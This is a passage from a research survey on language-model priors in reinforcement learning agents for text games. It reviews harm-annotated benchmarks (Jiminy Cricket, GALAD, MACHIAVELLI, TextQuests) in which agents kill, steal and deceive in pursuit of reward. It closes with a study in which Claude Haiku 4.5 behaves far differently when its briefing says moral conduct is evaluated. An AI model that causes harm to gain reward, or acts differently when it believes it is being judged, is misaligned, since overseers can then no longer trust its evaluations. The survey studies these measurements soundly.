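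MC-LAVE-RL, a baseline by Jang and colleagues, uses word meaning in its search in another way. It gives a command a larger bonus if similar commands have earned high values. In *Zork I*, for example, "take lantern" gets a larger bonus because picking things up often leads to reward. In the first round of search, this agent scored 30.4, compared with 31.9 for a similar agent without the bonus. By the fourth round, after training between searches, it scored 43.8 and the other agent 35.2. This fits how the bonus works, since similarity to successful commands helps little before the agent has had some successes.

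On *Balances*, a game built around invented magic spells, MC-DML and MC-LAVE-RL both scored 10 out of 50, the same as GPT-3.5 alone.

### Training with and without the penalty

The remaining arrangement trains a language model as the policy itself. Yan and colleagues' comparison of training with and without a KL penalty appears to be the only one published for a text game such as ALFWorld. They used PPO to train Flan-T5 small, which has under a billion parameters, following the approach of the earlier *Grounding* study of Flan-T5. One version received only the game's reward. The other, GFlan-Prior, also received a penalty for departing from five actions sampled from the much larger Qwen-1.5 7B.

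The version with the penalty did far better and roughly matched DQN-Prior. Five samples worked better than one, probably because they more often included the best action. The penalty's strength, α, also mattered a good deal. With a large α the policy copied Qwen's suggestions, and with a small α it explored more freely. GFlan-Prior was more sensitive to α than DQN-Prior was to its softmax temperature.

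This penalty gives the agent knowledge from a stronger model. When an agent never completes a task, its reward gives it nothing to learn from, but the penalty still pushes it towards sensible actions. Most researchers who train language models instead use the penalty to keep a model close to its own earlier state. The prior remains even without that kind of penalty, because training still starts from the pretrained weights and the model still generates its own attempts.

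Evidence on this second use comes mainly from mathematics. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters with and without the penalty. Average accuracy on five sets of problems rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. All five sets test mathematics, so they would not show whether the model forgot anything else. The penalty did more harm in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), where it pulled the model back until it was almost identical to the reference model. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), progress on competition problems then levelled off, and the developers dropped the penalty.

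The survey lists several other projects that got strong results without the penalty, and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still improved substantially. *DAPO* (2025) gives the usual reason for omitting it, which is that a model learning to reason at length has to diverge far from the initial model.

These results are consistent with the one from ALFWorld. The mathematics model could already solve many problems before training, so it had successes to learn from, whereas Flan-T5 small had almost none. A penalty that pulls the agent towards a better player should help most when successes are rare, but pulling Flan-T5 towards its own starting point would not have helped it much.

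One might also expect a penalty to keep behaviour varied. *RAGEN* (2025) gives examples from a bandit task in which a model's reasoning was diverse before reward training and repetitive afterwards. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in ALFWorld, where one trained agent repeated an invalid command until it ran out of steps and another walked back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

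But staying close to the original model prevents loops only if the original model doesn't loop. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, with no reward training on the games, often got stuck too. They had to make it choose an action at random after it took the same action five times in the same state.

Dupty and colleagues instead penalise the agent whenever it receives an observation that has already appeared in the same episode. ALFWorld gives the same reply to different failed commands, so this rule penalises every failure after the first, whichever command caused it. They report higher success rates than recent methods and fewer invalid and repeated actions, in both ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. The rule also penalises returning to an unchanged room, which is a drawback in games that require backtracking.

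The best evidence on generalisation concerns reward training itself. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 models to play generated TextWorld games without giving them a list of valid commands. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 17% to 88% in games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution.

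The same training raised its success from 3% to 27% in games with eight rooms and twelve objects, compared with 51% for training directly on such games. Longer solutions were harder for the model trained on the small games. It reached 12% in games that needed eight steps, with four rooms and six objects, while direct training reached 59%. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained the model on games with eight rooms but only three objects, it did as well in the games with eight rooms and twelve objects as a model trained directly on them.

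Reward training can therefore improve a language model's play even in games it was not trained on, at least when the same generator produces all the games. Repeating these transfer tests at several penalty strengths, including zero, would show whether keeping the policy close to the original model helps in new games or only slows learning in the training games.

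## Conduct that the score does not record: games annotated for harm

In *Zork I*, a player earns points for climbing into someone else's house through a window. The score therefore does not measure whether a language prior made an agent more reluctant to break in or steal. To study that, researchers have labelled harmful actions in text games and counted them separately from points.

### Labels in the source code

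Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, annotated 25 Infocom adventures. A team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking every place where an action has moral significance. The resulting benchmark, Jiminy Cricket, therefore covers any action an agent takes, including one that no human player has tried.

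Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and its degree of seriousness, from 1 to 3. Killing a person has degree 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. The labels are *pro tanto*, meaning an action counts as bad if it has a bad aspect, even if the circumstances might justify it. The immorality score adds up the degrees of all actions that harm others in an episode, so a score of 3 could mean one murder or three trespasses.

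The games award points by a different standard. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are labeled immoral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another gives no points for helping an old man.

### CALM with and without a moral judge

Hendrycks and colleagues retrained CALM's action generator on data that excluded the 25 games and paired it with a DRRN as before. In each game, the agent trained for 15,000 steps from each of five starting points spaced along the walkthrough. Episodes were limited to 100 actions.

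A second agent added a separate judge, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on everyday moral questions. The judge reads a short sentence such as "I kill troll." If its immorality rating exceeds a threshold, the agent lowers the command's Q-value:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10

Subtracting 10 from a command's Q-value divides its odds in the softmax by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a harmful command has a Q-value 3 higher than a harmless one, the plain agent chooses the harmful command about 20 times as often, while the agent with the judge chooses it about once for every 1,100 times it chooses the harmless one. The agent with the judge would still favor a harmful command if its Q-value were more than 10 higher.

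| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from CALM's list | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Plain CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with RoBERTa as judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with the true labels as judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The judge reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but that is roughly how much higher immorality is for the plain agent than for the agent with the judge. Half of the reduction comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Over the other 23 games, immorality fell from 2.53 to 1.88, or 26%.

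When its actions were judged using the true labels, the agent caused hardly any harm and still earned nearly as many points. Most of the points these agents can reach evidently don't require harm. But the agents complete less than 4% of the games, and the experts who finish them accumulate far more immorality. In *Zork I*, using the true labels cut completion from 5.32% to 2.57%, perhaps because many early points depend on entering the house and taking things.

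### What CALM learned from players

Players attack trolls and take jewels because the games encourage it. CALM's generator imitates players, so it is likely to propose attacks and thefts too. It learns to predict commands such as "kill troll with sword" regardless of what the player thinks of killing outside the game.

Comparing the trained agent with one that chose at random from CALM's list helps separate the generator's contribution from the effect of reward. Training raised immorality from 2.75 to 3.13, but the entire increase comes from *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Over the other games, the random agent averages 2.60 and the trained one 2.53. In most games, the harmful commands were already on the list, and reward training had little overall effect on how likely the agent was to use them.

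In *Moonmist*, one of the two exceptions, training raised immorality from 4.69 to 9.31 and nearly tripled completion. The agent with the judge completed slightly more of the game with an immorality of only 2.70, so the harm was unnecessary. In *Starcross*, the other exception, immorality rose from 4.34 to 10.76 while completion stayed just below zero. The agent gained no points from the extra harm, but the reward apparently did not discourage it either.

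None of this shows that a prior learned from players makes an agent more harmful than it would be without one. NAIL, the agent built largely from rules, had an immorality of 2.59, but it played for 300 steps instead of at most 100 and has a small language model of its own. A DRRN choosing from the list of admissible actions would be a better comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues rebuilt that list for their games but left it out of the main experiments because it took too long to compute.

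### GALAD: moral judgement in the generator's training

A judge can also act earlier, when the generator learns which commands to propose. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, took this approach with an agent called GALAD. Its judge is Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters that learned from 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. Delphi is too slow to consult at every step of play, so it rates the generator's training examples in advance. GPT-2 then learns from those examples with the loss

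L = −λ · (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · log p(a | c)

where λ is a constant and P(bad | c, a) is Delphi's probability that command a is bad in context c.

Suppose players attack a bear as often as they feed it, and Delphi gives attacking a 0.9 probability of being bad and feeding a 0.1 probability. Attacking then has a weight of 0.1 in GPT-2's training loss and feeding a weight of 0.9, so GPT-2 minimises the loss by making feeding nine times as probable as attacking. In general, the loss is lowest when each command's probability is proportional to how often players type it, multiplied by 1 − P(bad). GPT-2 can still propose the attack, but the list of commands it samples will often omit it. The DRRN chooses from that list and trains on game reward alone.

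Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested GALAD on Jiminy Cricket, with one game different. They counted harmful actions without weighting them by severity and included harm to the player, so their scores are not comparable with those above.

| Agent | Harm | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CALM | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| CALM with RoBERTa as judge | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same, with GALAD's training data | 2.16 | 3.62% |
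| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with Delphi's preference reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% |
| GALAD with the true labels as a further judge | 0.45 | 3.52% |

The 25% reduction in the abstract is in harm per percentage point of completion, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell by 15% relative to CALM with the RoBERTa judge, and by 42% relative to the agent trained on the same data as GALAD. The second comparison is a better measure of what Delphi's weighting contributed.

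That third agent also provides the clearest evidence that the generator's training examples affect conduct. GALAD's data add recordings of programs that play other games perfectly to the ClubFloyd transcripts. With the same RoBERTa judge, the extra data raised harm from 1.48 to 2.16. Perfect play apparently involves more harm than ordinary play. The agent's completion figures are less reliable because, for the last five games in the table, they match plain CALM's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

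With Delphi's preference reversed, so that GPT-2 learned more from the commands rated bad, the agent had a slightly lower harm score than plain CALM. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude from its results that beneficial behaviour is the better default even for earning points. They state that the reversed agent did worse than the RoBERTa-judged agents on every metric, but it completed 3.49% of the games, while one of the RoBERTa-judged agents completed 3.39%.

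Both teams also tried including the moral judgement in the reward. Hendrycks and colleagues deducted 0.5 points for each action judged immoral. Even with the true labels, this reduced immorality only to 1.26, compared with 0.13 when the labels lowered the Q-values directly. An agent has to commit a harmful act before it can learn from the deduction, and half a point is small relative to a treasure worth 5 or 10. Adding a reward deduction to GALAD reduced its completion to 2.45% and raised its harm to 1.53.

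### MACHIAVELLI: a pretrained encoder trained on reward

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 games in which the player chooses from a menu of actions. Its labels cover more than 572,000 scenes and include killing, deception, spying and the pursuit of power. The reward-trained agent is a modified DRRN. Because the games supply the actions, it uses a language model, DeBERTa-v3-large (a successor to BERT), to encode them rather than generate them.

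In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of agent for 50,000 steps on each of ten test games. They compared it with Llama 2 7B, which chose from the menu using only a prompt. The harm scores below are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
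| DRRN with DeBERTa | 29.7% | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| The same, with a harm penalty | 27.7% | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Prompted Llama 2 | 12.8% | 104 | 81 | 107 |
| Llama 2 with an ethical prompt | 12.4% | 97 | 77 | 108 |

The reward-trained agent committed 62% more violations than random play. Some of this may be because a better player gets further and has more chances to do harm. But the agent with the penalty kept 93% of the points with only 6% more violations than random play, so most of the extra harm was not needed to score.

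Llama 2's low total is weak evidence of restraint, because the model earned hardly more points than random play. Its killing score of 81 is more informative, since random choice would give 100. The ethical prompt reduced violations somewhat but had no effect on deception.

### Representing harm and valuing its absence

The harm penalty in MACHIAVELLI also comes from DeBERTa. Researchers fine-tuned a second copy to predict harm, and the agent subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of actions with high predicted harm. The agent committed 162 violations when it used DeBERTa only as an encoder for learning from reward, and 106 when it also applied the penalty. Pretraining gave DeBERTa enough knowledge of language to learn to recognise harm, but nothing in the game's reward made the agent avoid it.

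The simplified value network, Q(v) = w · v, shows why. Suppose the encoder's vector has two coordinates, one for whether an action gets the player a key and one for whether it hurts someone. Asking a guard for the key is encoded as (1, 0), and stabbing him to take it is encoded as (1, 1). If both actions earn 5 points, training on reward gives the weights w = (5, 0). The encoder gives the two actions different vectors, but both have a Q-value of 5, so the agent chooses each half the time.

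If the game adds 2 points for winning a fight, the weights become (5, 2). The agent now prefers to stab the guard, and will prefer harmful actions in scenes it has never encountered, because the same coordinate marks harm there. A good representation of harm can therefore help an agent generalise a preference for harmful actions. An encoder represents harm if its vectors distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, but whether the agent values avoiding harm depends on how that distinction affects its choices.

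This also limits what freezing an encoder can achieve. A frozen encoder keeps its information about stabbing from pretraining, but the network that computes Q-values may not use it. If training on reward updates the encoder, some of that information may also be lost. The agent could behave the same way in either case, but researchers could distinguish the two by training a simple classifier to predict the harm labels from the agent's vectors. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers detected labelled attributes with an average accuracy of 88.8%, but these were separate ModernBERT networks that took the text as input, so the result shows that the text contains the information, not that the agent's vectors do.

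A language model that proposes or ranks commands can influence conduct more directly, as long as reward doesn't outweigh its proposals or rankings. But this reduces harm only if the model assigns a low probability to harmful commands such as stabbing, and a model trained to imitate players may not.

### Fictional victims and disputed labels

Killing a troll in *Zork I* hurts nobody, so the ClubFloyd players who did it were not behaving badly. A language model that recognises that it is playing a game might reasonably attack the troll and still refuse to help with real violence. Harm scores from games are therefore a poor guide to how such a model would act outside them.

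The objection is weaker for a DRRN. Its loss depends only on the texts and the rewards, so it would learn the same Q-values if the same words described real events. The fictional setting also doesn't explain a difference between two agents that play the same games under the same labels.

The labels are open to dispute. Two of Jiminy Cricket's annotators separately labelled 42 scenes and agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact label 95% of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled scenes, along with the 15 preceding turns. The crowdworkers considered 81% of the scenes morally significant, but agreed with the original label on good or bad only 67% of the time and matched it exactly 24% of the time. The annotators applied a rubric that ignores context, whereas the crowdworkers judged each action in its story. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also warn that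 the annotations lean heavily towards Western norms.

### Newer language models in the same games

Phan and colleagues adapted Jiminy Cricket's labels for TextQuests, in which prompted language models play each game for up to 500 steps. The prompt sets finishing the game as the goal and includes nothing about ethics. The harm score is again the sum of the degrees of all harmful actions, averaged over games. TextQuests episodes are much longer than CALM's, so the harm totals can't be compared.

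Models that made similar progress did different amounts of harm. Grok 4 made 31.2% progress with a harm score of 30.4, while o3 made 30.9% progress with a score of 18.7. GPT-5 made the most progress and had a harm score of 17.2. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Much of the harm did not help the models advance. With the hint booklets, o3's progress nearly doubled to 60.4%, but its harm score fell slightly, to 17.2. When Phan and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro continue without hints from 500 to 800 steps, its progress rose by 2.2 percentage points while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the same pattern in CALM, which earned most of its points early in an episode but kept causing harm at a nearly constant rate.

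The Center for AI Safety still uses these harm measures. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it ranks frontier models by their average over six tests of risky behaviour, two of which are MACHIAVELLI and TextQuests' harm score. A model's overall rank therefore does not show how it behaves in the games.

Recent work on language-model agents outside these games finds a similar separation between judgement and conduct. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a knowing–doing gap and warns that a model could do well on a test of moral judgement and still behave badly as an autonomous agent. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. When the briefing listed moral conduct among the evaluation criteria, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature, and it went ahead in 4.5% of its encounters with animals,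 compared with 98.4% under a neutral briefing.
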